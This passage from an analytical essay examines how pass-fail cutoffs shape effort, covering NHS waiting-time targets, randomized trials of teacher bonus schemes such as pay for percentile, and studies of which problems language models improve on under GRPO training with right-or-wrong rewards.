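Patients might have survived because doctors treated them sooner or because hospitals admitted more of them. To separate these explanations, Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses. The target cut waits most for the most serious conditions, and deaths also fell most for these, but admissions rose no more than for other conditions. They also compared days when wards were full with days when they had room. On full days, the target led to fewer extra admissions but had similar effects on waits and deaths. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths. The IFS adds that deaths fell most among patients with sepsis, stroke and diseases of the blood vessels, for whom prompt treatment matters, while there was no effect for several cancers.

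This is the strongest reason to think that cutoffs can do more than distort decisions. The target did distort them, as the placeholder admissions show, but it also directed attention to people who needed it. Someone with a sprained wrist usually leaves well within four hours, while someone with a serious illness that is hard to diagnose needs tests and specialists and is much more likely to approach the limit. The borderline cases in an emergency department therefore include many of the patients who would benefit most from faster care. Schools have no similar reason to expect that students just below the proficiency level need help more than those far below it.

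The mortality estimate depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff moved forward were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours. If staff left the sickest behind because they were too unstable to move, the patients remaining after four hours would be unusually likely to die, and comparing the others with them would make the target appear to save lives even if it had no effect.

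The researchers tested this with traits that the target cannot change. They explain in a VoxEU article that hospitals can move older patients forward but cannot change their age, so after adjusting for composition, the target should have no effect on age. They found none on age or on the risk of death predicted from patients' age, sex, medical history and arrival by ambulance. The patients whom staff moved had slightly worse medical histories than the rest, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low. Staff also rarely had much choice about whom to move, because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit at once, and about as many doctors on shift.

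These checks are reassuring but incomplete. The predictions explained only 6% of the variation in deaths. A low figure is normal for a rare outcome, but doctors may have seen differences between patients that the records do not capture. The estimate also comes from years when hospitals were close to the 95% standard, so it may not hold at departments that now miss the limit for a quarter of their patients.

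### Who waited longer

If staff drop other work to help a patient who has been there for three hours and fifty minutes, someone else should wait longer. Gruber and colleagues tested this by predicting each new arrival's length of stay from age, diagnosis and other details. Arrivals predicted to stay at least three hours waited longer when more patients were ahead of them, especially when those patients were close to the four-hour limit. This delay was largest for arrivals predicted to stay between three and a half and four hours. Arrivals with shorter predicted stays also waited longer when the department was busy, but patients near the limit delayed them no more than other patients did.

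Staff therefore moved effort toward borderline cases mainly at the expense of similar patients who had arrived later, many of whom would get priority themselves as they approached four hours. In planned treatment, the patients who waited longer as a result were often quite different from those treated sooner.

*The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care* (Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso, 2015) covers 52 hospitals between 1997 and 2005. During this period, the government lowered its limit on waits for planned surgery in steps from 18 months to six. At almost every hospital, operations clustered before the limit. Both long and short waits fell at 33% of hospitals. At 58%, long waits disappeared, but patients who would once have had surgery quickly waited longer, and at three hospitals everyone waited longer.

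At Hammersmith Hospital in London, waits fell for all patients while the waiting-time limits were loose. As the limit dropped to nine months and then six, the hospital treated fewer patients in their first months on the list. This resembles the school evidence, in which a demanding cutoff separated borderline students from the rest more than an easy one did.

Dimakou and colleagues then asked whether patients did worse at hospitals that had made short waits longer. In 2005, patients at these hospitals had about 1.5 times the odds of dying in the hospital or moving to another hospital or ward for further care, compared with patients elsewhere. Deaths alone did not differ, and only about 0.12% of patients died in the hospital. Before the targets, these hospitals had done no worse on the combined measure, which suggests that the change in waiting patterns mattered. But the result lost statistical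 significance when the researchers allowed for similarities among patients at the same hospital, and became significant again only when they excluded specialist hospitals. Patients at these hospitals were also more likely to have long stays, but this was already true before the targets. The researchers also note that Propper and colleagues (2010), who measured hospitals' responses by how many patients were close to the limit, found no systematic effect on outcomes.

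The harm to patients is therefore uncertain, but the difference in waiting patterns is clear. Hospitals that became faster for everyone and hospitals that made some patients wait longer to benefit others both had a spike before a limit, so a spike is not enough to tell them apart.

### Hospitals at exactly 92%

Managers, doctors and regulators told Gruber and colleagues that emergency departments tried each day to get as many patients as possible out within four hours, not just 95%. Trusts treated the 18-week standard for planned care differently. Quinn and colleagues collected monthly figures from about 130 trusts between January 2016 and September 2021 and looked for a spike at the required 92%. They estimated how common each percentage was, separately above and below 92%, and checked whether the two estimates matched at 92%.

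In every financial year from 2015/16 to 2019/20, few trusts fell just short of the 92% target, many were at 92%, and numbers dropped steeply above it. The spike shrank slightly after the NHS dropped its fines, but it persisted. Quinn and colleagues suspect that trusts still wanted to avoid looking worse than their peers.

Trusts can arrive at a spike like this from below or above the standard. A trust at 91% may push to reach it, and a trust at 95% may let its waits grow because it has no reason to stay so far above. The shortage of trusts just below 92% suggests that some pushed upward. The steep drop in the number of trusts above 92% could come from trusts that stopped improving once they passed or from trusts that slipped down toward the standard. The spike therefore doesn't show that patients overall waited less than they would have without the standard.

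Over the same period, the median trust's share of patients within 18 weeks fell from 92% to 85%. It then fell to 64% in 2020/21, when the pandemic disrupted planned care, and the spike disappeared. This is consistent with trusts responding only to a cutoff within reach, but it is weak evidence that they gave up, because so few trusts were near 92% that the test could detect almost nothing. Quinn and colleagues think trusts far from the standard probably feel that more effort is futile, but accept that some may have tried and failed.

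Other NHS waiting-time targets take much the same form (King's Fund, *Hidden from the targets*, 2018), so researchers can run the same test on them. The results for cancer care are mixed. One standard requires 85% of patients to start treatment within 62 days of referral, and trusts clustered at 85% in every financial year from 2010/11 to 2022/23. Another requires 93% of patients to see a specialist within two weeks, and a third requires 96% to start treatment within 31 days of the decision to treat. Each of these two had a statistically clear spike at its threshold in only three years.

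Most trusts met the 31-day standard easily. For years they averaged 98% or 99%, so few were close enough to the 96% cutoff for it to matter. In 2022/23 the average fell to 95%, and a spike appeared that year. The 62-day standard was harder to meet. It covers several steps between referral and treatment, which gives a trust more chances to speed up a delayed patient's care.

### Patients who are already late

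A patient who has spent more than four hours in an emergency department can no longer improve the hospital's percentage, so staff may have less reason to hurry. Gruber and colleagues' method cannot fully test this, because it assumes that the target had no effect on stays longer than 6 hours 40 minutes. If staff left some late patients waiting beyond that point, the smooth curve would include those stays as if they were normal.

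Dimakou, Parkin and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of government targets on waiting times for elective surgery*, calculated the chance that a patient still waiting for planned surgery would be admitted at each point in the wait. In 2001/02, when the limit was 15 months, the chance in three large specialties rose sharply as patients approached the limit and fell once they passed it. When the limit dropped to 12 months the next year, the peaks came earlier, so the limit very probably caused them. The fall afterward is harder to interpret. Hospitals may have given late patients lower priority, but those still waiting also included people who had postponed surgery or were too ill for it.

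Whether treating a late patient helps a hospital meet its target depends on which patients the target counts. An older target required that 90% of the patients a hospital admitted in a month had waited less than 18 weeks. A hospital that admitted 100 patients could therefore include only ten late ones, those who had waited 18 weeks or more, even if 50 were on its list. If it admitted 30 of them, it would fail the target because it had treated the people who had waited longest. *18-weeks targets push pressured Trusts into perverse patient scheduling*, by Gooroo, a company that sells planning software, suggests a way to spot hospitals that held late patients back. It looks for services that start a month with too many late patients on the list but still pass the target for admitted patients.

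In *England breaches 18 weeks. But in a good way*, Findlay (2014) welcomed the news that England as a whole had missed the 90% target for the first time. He preferred the 92% standard because it counts the people still waiting and so deters hospitals from building up a backlog. A trust below 92% still gains from treating patients who are already past 18 weeks, so Quinn and colleagues' claim that the standard gives no encouragement to treat them is true only of trusts that already meet it.

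Treating patients early in their wait lowers the percentage. The trust at 91.5% has 850 late patients on a list of 10,000. If it treats 55 people at week five, the list shrinks but the number of late patients doesn't, so the figure falls slightly. If it instead lets another 625 short-waiting patients build up on the list, it reaches 92% without treating any late ones.

Some patients in England wait for no medical reason. *Half of ICBs delaying patient care by imposing ‘minimum waiting times’* (Dean, 2026) reports that 17 of the country's 36 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local NHS care, impose minimum waits of 12 to 16 weeks for some procedures, including hip, knee and cataract surgery. The boards are trying to manage tight budgets, and there is no evidence that they also want to improve their waiting-time percentages. But a minimum wait below 18 weeks does not by itself count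 against a hospital under the standard, even though it can leave a patient in pain for three months longer.

### The push to meet the March 2026 target

The share of NHS waits within 18 weeks rose from 62.6% in February 2026 to 65.3% in March, just above that month's temporary target of 65%, according to The Independent's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* (2026). The share had been 59.8% a year earlier, so about half of the year's improvement came in the final month. Given the size of the list, roughly 230,000 fewer waits exceeded 18 weeks in March than in February.

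The NHS had paid an extra £120 million for a "sprint" before the deadline, according to the news report *NHS hits 16-week waiting list target after ‘remarkable efforts’ from staff*. The Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) explains that such sprints often consist of additional evening and weekend clinics, which are hard to keep up. Later months suggest that the gain was real but the pace did not last, with the figure still around 65% in October. In *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, Kirby (2026) reports a Health Foundation projection that, on recent trends, 92% of patients will be treated within 35 weeks by 2029, nearly twice the promised 18.

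Over the year to March, the share of waits longer than 18 weeks fell by about a seventh, while the share longer than a year fell by almost half, from 2.4% to 1.3%. Trusts therefore do not seem to have met the target by ignoring the people who had waited longest. They had a separate reason to treat these patients, because another temporary target limited waits of more than a year to 1% of the list. There were still 94,400 waits longer than a year, compared with an average of 1,670 in 2019/20.

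Whether trusts chose easier patients is an open question. They had a reason to, since a late cataract patient and a late spinal patient count the same and the cataract operation is much shorter. National totals do not show how difficult the treated cases were. To find out, researchers would have to take patients who had waited equally long and compare the mix of operations in the weeks before the deadline with the mix at other times.

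### Changed care or changed records

Hospitals can also meet a target by recording false times. Gruber and colleagues checked for this in emergency departments by looking at the last digit of each recorded stay in minutes. In accurate records, the digits 0 to 9 should be about equally common. If staff often wrote down 239 minutes for patients who had stayed longer, there would be too many nines. They concluded that staff had probably misrecorded less than 1% of stays. The test could miss false times that were more varied, but other evidence suggests that false records were not the main cause of the spike. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points and risked large fines, which they could easily have avoided if rewriting times had been routine.

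The fall in deaths is also hard to explain by false records. If staff had only written down earlier times for typical late patients, those patients would have been no more likely to survive, and no fall in deaths would remain after adjusting for composition. The placeholder admissions are less clear. The patient did move to a ward and the recorded time was accurate, but the move stopped the clock without adding much treatment.

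Quinn and colleagues had only monthly percentages for each trust, so they could not tell whether trusts at 92% had treated more patients or changed their reporting. The 2026 figures raise a similar problem because some patients leave the list through "unreported removals", without any report that treatment has started. NHS England has begun to publish a breakdown of these removals based on a sample. The Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS ‘sprint’* calls this a step toward transparency but warns that the statistics are still far from simple to interpret. Some removals are proper corrections, such as deleting a duplicate entry, but removing a late patient from the list raises a trust's percentage as much as operating on that patient would.

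## What randomized trials of teacher pay show

Randomized trials can separate the effect of a reward from other differences between schools, which school records can't fully do. Researchers draw lots to decide which teachers work under which bonus scheme, so later differences in test scores come from the schemes or from chance. Several such trials have tested pay for percentile, a scheme with no cutoff that was proposed as a remedy for triage. In Tanzania, it did no better than a simpler scheme with several cutoffs.

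### How pay for percentile works

The economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal set out the scheme in 2012. Suppose ten teachers at ten schools take part. The organizers group students who had the same score last year, with one student from each class in every group. At the end of this year they test the students again and pay each teacher $1 for every other student in the group that her student outscores. The table shows three students in one teacher's class, and what their results would add to a count of passes if the pass mark were 60.

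| Score last year | Score this year | Rivals outscored, out of 9 | Bonus | Extra passes at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 | 7 | $7 | 0 |
| 58 | 61 | 3 | $3 | 1 |
| 90 | 93 | 6 | $6 | 0 |

Only the middle student adds a pass, even though that student improved less than most others who started at 58. Under pay for percentile, the teacher earns the most from the weakest student, who is still far from passing.

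Each rival's score works like a small cutoff, which in effect makes every student a borderline case. The rivals started at the same level as the student, so some of them usually have similar scores, and a little more progress can move the student ahead of them.

The scheme also fixes the budget in advance. Ten students make 45 pairs, so each group costs $45 however well everyone does. Because only the order of the scores matters, a point doesn't have to mean the same thing at every level of ability. The organizers can also change the type of test each year, which makes it harder to drill for. But they have to track each child from one year to the next.

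Barlevy and Neal proved that under pay for percentile, with the right size of bonus, teachers will choose the amount of effort that is best for society. The proof assumes that the contests are fair and that a teacher's effort adds to learning linearly. The best allocation of effort can be unequal. If an hour of teaching adds more for students who already know more, teachers have a reason to give those students more time.

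### Several cutoffs or none in Tanzania

Another way to spread effort is to use more cutoffs. In the earlier example with one cutoff at 60, a five-point lesson was worth about 40 times as much to the school for a student at 58 as for one at 30. With cutoffs at 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, the same lesson would add about a third of a pass for any student between 30 and 75. The cutoffs need to be close enough together, however. With cutoffs only at 20, 60 and 100, the lesson would add 0.20 of a pass for a student at 58 but 0.06 for one at 40.

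Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, compared the two approaches in 180 Tanzanian public primary schools. They assigned 60 schools to a scheme with several cutoffs, 60 to pay for percentile, and 60 to no bonuses. The trial ran in 2015 and 2016 and covered math, Kiswahili (the language of instruction) and English in grades one to three. Each scheme had a budget of about $3 per student, and the average bonus was roughly half a month's pay.

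Under the first scheme, teachers earned money for each skill a student mastered. In first-grade math, the skills were counting, recognizing numbers, comparing them, adding and subtracting. The payment per pass was a fixed sum for the skill divided by the number of students who passed it, so harder skills paid more. In the first year, teachers earned about $1.74 for each third grader who could multiply and $0.33 for each who could add. Under pay for percentile, teachers earned $1.77 per subject for a student in the top 1% of a group and $0.89 for a student in the middle.

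Neither scheme gave teachers a reason to keep weak students away from the test, because a Tanzanian teacher earned nothing for an absent student. Texas schools, by contrast, could improve their pass rate by removing students from the count. In the second year, teachers in both groups got more of their students to take the test.

Mbiti and colleagues also modeled how teachers would respond to the two schemes. The model predicted that teachers would put in more effort overall under pay for percentile, and would focus on middling students under the cutoff scheme. The table shows the actual effects after two years, in standard deviations, compared with schools that had no bonuses. The researchers used one test that determined the bonuses and another, given to a sample of students, that had no consequences for teachers.

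| | Several cutoffs, bonus test | Pay for percentile, bonus test | Several cutoffs, research test | Pay for percentile, research test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Kiswahili | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Math and Kiswahili combined | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| English, grade 3 only | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

(The combined score has its own scale, so its effect is not the average of the two rows above it.)

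The cutoffs worked at least as well as pay for percentile in math and Kiswahili. Students under the cutoffs scored about 0.10 SD higher on the combined bonus test, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The gap on the research test is smaller and could easily be chance. The English results are harder to interpret because the government was removing English from the curriculum in grades one and two and gave schools little guidance on how to teach it in grade three.

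Effects on the bonus test were generally larger, probably because teachers encouraged students to try harder on it. The extra test-takers also add some uncertainty. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who they were, the cutoffs might have had no effect on math.

### Who gained in Tanzania

The researchers divided students into five equal groups by their scores before the trial. In the first year, the strongest students tended to gain most under both schemes, more clearly so under pay for percentile. In the second year, gains were similar across the five groups under both schemes. The research test is a weak check on this because it had only about 325 students per group under each scheme, but the bonus test covered nearly 60,000 students and also showed no clear difference.

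Other results suggest that teachers didn't neglect the weakest students. In the second year, 14% of students in schools without bonuses were in a lower grade than expected. Bonuses based on cutoffs reduced this share by about 3 percentage points, while pay for percentile had no such effect. Teachers earned no bonus for science, but science scores didn't fall under either scheme, so the gains don't seem to have come at the expense of other subjects.

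Mbiti and colleagues also looked for bunching at the cutoffs. Most students scored well above or well below them, with no excess at the line, and the researchers took this as evidence that teachers had not targeted borderline students. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because triage need not cause bunching. In Neal and Schanzenbach's model, a school raises the students it helps well past the cutoff to protect against bad luck. Teachers also can't control a child's score as precisely as a hospital can time a patient's release to just under four hours. The results by starting score are a better test of whether teachers targeted borderline students.

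In the second year, the scheme raised the pass rate for multiplication by 5 percentage points, from 11%, and the pass rate for addition by 4 points, from 60%. It had no effect on counting, which 94% of first graders could already do. This fits the theory that a cutoff gives teachers little reason to help when nearly everyone passes.

Counting is also where pay for percentile did better in the first year, raising the pass rate by 3 points, from 93%, while the cutoffs barely changed it. Nearly all first graders could already count, and under the cutoffs a teacher earned only $0.24 for teaching one who couldn't. But this is one comparison among many, and the gap had mostly closed by the second year.

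A 2018 draft of the study, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper's *Left Behind by Optimal Design*, gave a different account of who gained, reporting suggestive evidence that pay for percentile favored students who were already ahead. Its effects varied with students' starting scores in Kiswahili in both years and in math in the first year. Gains under the cutoffs were more even, except in English in the second year. The draft's explanation was that students who start with more knowledge gain more from teaching.

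The published paper emphasizes the combined score, where the difference disappears by the second year. Using one score instead of several reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real pattern, but it could also hide a real difference confined to Kiswahili. The safest reading is that pay for percentile was no fairer to weak students than the cutoffs were, even though fairness was one of its main attractions.

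### Why the simpler scheme kept up

Pay for percentile's weaker results are unlikely to be due to teachers misunderstanding it. The organizers compared it to a footrace in which fast runners compete only with other fast runners, and over 90% of teachers could say that a top-ranked student in a weak group would earn them more than a low-ranked student in a strong group.

A teacher can understand the rules and still not know how to respond. Under the cutoffs, teachers had a clear goal, such as teaching the class to subtract, and could see whether a student had reached it. Under pay for percentile, they had to beat teachers elsewhere in the country without knowing how those teachers' students were doing. Teachers under the cutoffs also expected larger bonuses, about 525,000 shillings compared with 430,000, which may have led to more effort. Both groups were far too optimistic, since the average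 payment was about 226,000 shillings (roughly $100).

Earlier experience with bonuses seems to have mattered as well. Many of the teachers had been eligible for them in a previous trial. In the first year, pay for percentile raised scores on the bonus test by 0.17 SD in schools where at least half the teachers had this experience, and had no positive effect in other schools. The cutoffs also worked better with teachers who had this experience. These teachers may have learned how to respond to bonuses, or they may have trusted that the money would arrive.

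The contests were also less fair than the theory requires. First graders had no earlier scores, so the organizers grouped them by their school's past results. When Mbiti and colleagues left out first grade, the second-year effects on the research test were 0.14 SD for the cutoffs and 0.11 SD for pay for percentile, much closer than with first grade included. On the bonus test, however, the cutoffs still had about twice the effect of pay for percentile.

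The cutoffs also cost less to run, at $7.23 per student per year compared with $8.73 for pay for percentile, because they did not require a test at the start. Per dollar, they raised scores on the bonus test about twice as much. A rule that is better in theory can therefore be the worse choice for a school system if it is harder for teachers to act on and for officials to run. The better choice could change over a longer period, since teachers may learn to drill for fixed skills, and pay for percentile makes it easier to change the test.

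### Pay for percentile or class averages in China

In western China, pay for percentile did better than two simpler schemes, neither of which used a cutoff. In *Pay by Design* (2016), Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues assigned sixth-grade math teachers in 216 rural schools to pay for percentile, a "levels" scheme, a "gains" scheme or no bonus. The levels scheme ranked teachers by their class's average score at the end of the year, and the gains scheme ranked them by the average improvement since the year before. The top bonus was one month's salary in some schools and two months' in others.

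After a year, pay for percentile had raised math scores by 0.13 to 0.15 SD, depending on the method of analysis. Neither of the other schemes had a statistically clear effect on average scores. Pay for percentile clearly beat the gains scheme, by about 0.15 SD. Its 0.06 SD lead over the levels scheme could be due to chance, although a comparison of the full range of scores favored pay for percentile. Doubling the bonus made no clear difference.

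These results don't conflict with Tanzania's, even though both studies had a scheme called "levels". In Tanzania the word meant a set of cutoffs, and in China it meant a class average, in which every student's points count equally. The Chinese trial therefore provides no direct evidence about cutoffs, but it does show that a reward without a cutoff can still steer effort.

To test for this, the researchers gave each teacher a list of 12 students and asked how much an extra hour of personal help a week would raise each one's score. Under both average-based schemes, the bonus had a more positive effect on the students teachers thought they could help most than on those they thought they could help least. The difference was about 0.2 SD under levels and 0.3 SD under gains. There was no clear difference under pay for percentile, but the data were too limited to show that this scheme differed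 from the other two.

Teachers disagreed about which students they could help most, with roughly equal numbers choosing the weakest, middle and strongest third. This may be why results under the average-based schemes showed no pattern by starting score, even though individual teachers seem to have favored some students. Under pay for percentile, students gained at all starting levels. Their teachers covered more of the advanced material, and students did better on both the easiest and the hardest questions.

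In *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China*, Chang, Wang and colleagues went further and tested an incentive that deliberately favored weak students. They cite a survey in which only 22% of low-achieving students in rural China said their teachers helped them, compared with 83% of high achievers. Their 2014–15 trial used 103 of the same schools and a new group of fifth graders. It compared teachers on their schools' usual pay with teachers on a version of pay for percentile that paid 60% more for progress by the bottom third. Scores rose by 0.10 SD on average and by 0.15 SD among low achievers, with small and uncertain gains for other students.

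No group in this second trial had ordinary pay for percentile, so it can't show how much the extra 60% contributed. But it suggests that a designer who wants to help the weakest students can openly pay more for their progress instead of relying on a cutoff that happens to be within their reach.

### Why textbooks mattered in Uganda

Schools in rural Uganda already faced a strong pass-fail reward. Students take a leaving exam at the end of seventh grade, and officials judge schools by the results. One district demoted 11 head teachers because so many of their students had failed. A student who drops out before the exam can't fail it, and one head teacher told researchers she felt she had to "narrow the bridge" between sixth and seventh grade. Her school had 104 students in sixth grade and 51 in seventh.

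Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2022), in *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, tested whether pay for percentile could counteract this pressure. They offered it to sixth-grade math teachers at about half of 302 schools for one year. Math scores did not rise overall, but a year after the bonuses ended, 60% of the students were still attending the school, compared with 56% without the scheme. In schools with math textbooks, attendance was 64% with the scheme and 57% without it. In schools without books, neither attendance nor learning improved.

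In an earlier version of the study, Gilligan and colleagues (2018) split students at the median starting score. In schools with textbooks, the stronger half gained 0.19 SD on questions from the fourth- to sixth-grade curriculum, about as much as students gained overall in a pay-for-percentile trial in Chicago Heights, Illinois. The weaker half made no clear gain.

The researchers had included questions from as low as first grade, and told teachers so, to make sure weak students' progress would count. But many of these students were years behind. At the start, the bottom quarter had got fewer than half of the first- and second-grade questions right, so a sixth-grade textbook was probably of little use to them.

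Teachers reported more effort whether or not their school had books, so the bonus seems to have motivated them in both cases, but some of them lacked a way to turn the effort into learning. The researchers did not hand out the books at random, however, and schools that had them may have been better in other ways too. Even so, the results are a reason not to blame every gap between strong and weak students on the reward. A cutoff can give a teacher a reason to neglect a child, but a child without a readable textbook may still fall behind after the cutoff is removed.

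### Trials with a single cutoff

The clearest trial of a single cutoff rewarded students or their parents instead of teachers. In *The Effect of Performance-Based Incentives on Educational Achievement*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2016) studied first-year high school students in Chicago Heights. Each month for eight months, students who met a standard for attendance, behavior, grades and test scores qualified for a reward worth $50 on average. Neither paying the parents instead nor awarding the money by lottery made a clear difference.

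The researchers expected students near the standard to respond most. The rewards raised the share of all students who met the standard by 4 to 6 percentage points. Among students the researchers had predicted to be at the threshold, the increase was 10 to 11 points, and these students accounted for most of the overall effect.

Part of this difference is arithmetic. Even if every student had improved by the same amount, a larger share of those near the standard would have crossed it, just as one lesson increased the chance of passing by the most for the student at 58. So the result doesn't prove that borderline students worked harder than the rest.

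Later results suggest that at least some of them did change how they worked. In the year after the rewards stopped, the borderline students were still 11 to 12 points more likely to be on track to graduate than similar students who had never been offered money. The effect then faded, and they were no more likely to finish high school.

Angrist and Lavy, in *The Effects of High Stakes High School Achievement Awards*, also studied a single pass mark. In randomly chosen Israeli schools, they offered cash to every student who passed the exams for the national matriculation certificate, which most colleges require. The share who earned it rose substantially among girls but not among boys, and the girls who responded already had a fairly good chance of passing. This fits the idea that a cutoff motivates people who can reach it, but doesn't explain why boys with similar chances did not respond.

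A reward without a cutoff may not motivate students at all. In the trials reported in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fryer (2011) paid students in Dallas for reading books, in New York for their results on interim tests and in Chicago for their grades. The payments had no clear effect on state test scores in any of the three cities, although the trials were too small to rule out worthwhile gains.

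Rewards for students test only half of the argument about triage, because a borderline student can work harder without taking anything from other students. A teacher who spends more time with that student may have less for others. To test this directly, researchers need to reward teachers based on a single cutoff and compare students at different distances from it.

The earlier Tanzanian trial came close, because its teacher bonuses used a single threshold. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) compared these bonuses with school grants and with a combination of the two. After two years, the grants alone had not raised test scores, and the bonuses alone had probably raised them a little. Together they raised scores by more than the sum of their separate effects, which fits the Ugandan finding that motivated teachers also need materials.

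That trial compared a single cutoff with no bonus, and the later one compared several cutoffs with pay for percentile. Neither trial directly compared one cutoff with several. The Tanzanian results therefore show that teachers can work under several cutoffs without neglecting the weakest students, but they don't show that the same teachers would have neglected those students under a single cutoff.

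## Where language models improve when trained on right-or-wrong rewards

GRPO gives the most weight to problems a model solves about half the time, which suggests the model will learn most from them. But what it learns from one problem also affects how it does on others, so researchers have measured how often models solve particular problems before and after training. Models improve slowly on hard problems, and most of the gain seems to come from problems they could already solve some of the time. It is less clear how much of this pattern is due to the low weight on hard problems, and whether training can also teach a model to solve problems it previously could not.

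### Hard problems that earn rewards but barely improve

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per problem. They called a problem hard if the model solved it in less than 10% of attempts before training, and easy otherwise. After training, the model still solved many hard problems in less than 10% of 32 rollouts, even though it had sometimes solved them during training and earned a reward. They called these problems "unlearnable".

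The table shows the results for the hard problems. MATH is a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and DeepScaleR is a set of about 40,000 math problems. The researchers trained each model three times and counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if the result was the same in all three runs.

| Model and training problems | Learnable | Unlearnable | No reward in at least one run | Other disagreement between runs |
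|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH levels 1–4 | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH levels 3–5 | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepScaleR | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

Fewer than a third of the hard problems were reliably learnable. But the 10% mark is itself a pass-fail cutoff, so a problem whose success rate rises from 1% to 9% counts as unlearnable, although its log-odds rise about as much as those of a problem that goes from 50% to 91%.

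In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest of the three models, which has half a billion parameters. They trained it five times for 120 steps on 1,023 MATH problems and kept the original groups. In their main run, the share of right answers rose by 0.38 per 100 steps on easy problems, 0.11 on learnable ones and 0.04 on "unlearnable" ones. The last group improved in all five runs, so "slow to learn" would be a better name for it.

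The size of that improvement is uncertain. The trend during training implies a gain of about 5 percentage points by step 120, but when the researchers tested the saved models directly, with 256 rollouts per problem, they found a gain of 12 to 13 points.

### Do the weights explain the gaps?

The fastest gains came on problems the study calls "easy", which are those with a starting pass rate of 10% or more. In a sample of 40 easy problems, the model's median score was 65 right answers out of 200, or about 33%, so many of them were borderline. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that gains should be fastest in the middle of the difficulty range. The study has no separate group for problems that the model almost always solved, so it can't show whether gains shrink on those problems.

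We can roughly check whether the gaps between the groups are about the right size. Suppose each problem had its own skill and GRPO used groups of 8. We can set the learning speed so that a problem starting at 33% gains 0.38 per 100 steps, then calculate how fast harder problems should improve. The starting rates come from Chakma and colleagues' samples. For learnable problems, their figures show only that the median was between 5.5% and 9%.

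| Group | Median starting pass rate | Predicted gain per 100 steps | Measured gain per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 0.38 (set to match) | 0.38 |
| Learnable | 5.5% to 9% | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Unlearnable | 4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The prediction gets the order of the groups' gains right and comes fairly close to their sizes. Low-weight problems get smaller updates, and the same gain in skill raises a 4% pass rate by fewer percentage points than a 33% pass rate. These two effects are enough to produce gaps like those in the data, without any special obstacle to learning the hardest problems. However, the calculation uses one typical problem for each group and ignores what the model learns from other problems.

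Some details fit less well. Chakma and colleagues counted how often each problem produced a mixed group of right and wrong answers. The average per run was 5.3 for easy problems, 3.1 for learnable ones and 2.1 for unlearnable ones. But 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems produced at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem, and the model still improved slowly on them.

They also checked whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation was limiting learning on hard problems. When an unlearnable problem produced a mixed group, the division multiplied the update by a factor about 17% larger than for an easy problem. The update was still roughly a seventh smaller, as usual for lopsided groups. Unlearnable and easy problems differed mainly in how often they produced an update.

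*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) mainly proposes a new algorithm, but its comparison with GRPO shows where gains can come from on a standard test. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base made 32 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. It never solved 63 of them, solved 410 at least once but no more than 75% of the time, and solved the other 27 more often than that. GRPO then raised the average pass rate from about 33% to 69%.

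Solving all 63 of the initially unsolved problems every time would have added only 12.6 of those 36 points. The 27 easiest problems could have added less than 1.4 points. So at least 22 points, about three-fifths of the gain, must have come from the 410 problems that the model could already solve sometimes. This group is too broad to show whether learning peaks at a pass rate of 50%. It also makes up 82% of the test, so it would supply much of the gain even if every problem improved equally.

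### Difficulty labels that change from test to test

All these studies sort problems by difficulty, which is hard to do accurately with only a few rollouts. A problem that a model solves 20% of the time has a 17% chance of producing no right answer in 8 attempts, which would make it look harder than it is. Two tests of the same model can therefore give different lists of hard problems.

Chakma and colleagues measured how much two such lists agree by dividing the number of problems on both lists by the number on at least one. They estimated agreement of 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 rollouts per problem, and reaching 0.90 about 242. They tested the method by predicting the agreement for 40 and 64 rollouts before collecting the data, and both results fell within the predicted ranges.

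The exact numbers apply only to this model and these problems. Most of the disagreement comes from problems near the 10% cutoff, so a set with few such problems would need fewer rollouts. But 8 and 16 are common group sizes in training, so a developer who judges difficulty from a single group should expect many mistakes.

The way Chen and colleagues combined their training runs makes the list of unlearnable problems even less stable. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 problems that their model solved at most 10% of the time in 128 attempts. Each of their five runs, taken alone, gave between 145 and 150 unlearnable problems. When they applied the published rule to all five runs, only 74 were left, because the rule drops a problem if even one run produced no reward on it. Dropping a problem only if all five runs produced no reward on it left 228.

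Under this rule, each extra run is another chance to drop a problem, whereas extra runs normally make a measurement more precise. A model that can sometimes solve a problem will eventually solve it often enough in one of the tests to exceed the cutoff, which removes the problem from the list. The rule also drops problems the model can never solve, because they earn no reward, so the list would be almost empty after enough runs.

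Training causes only part of the disagreement. When the researchers tested a single model twice with 32 rollouts per problem, the lists disagreed about 81% as much as lists from separately trained models. The finding that the unlearnable group improves slowly on average still holds, since it appeared in every run with the same 156 problems, but the label on any single problem is much less reliable.

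### The token limit as a second cutoff

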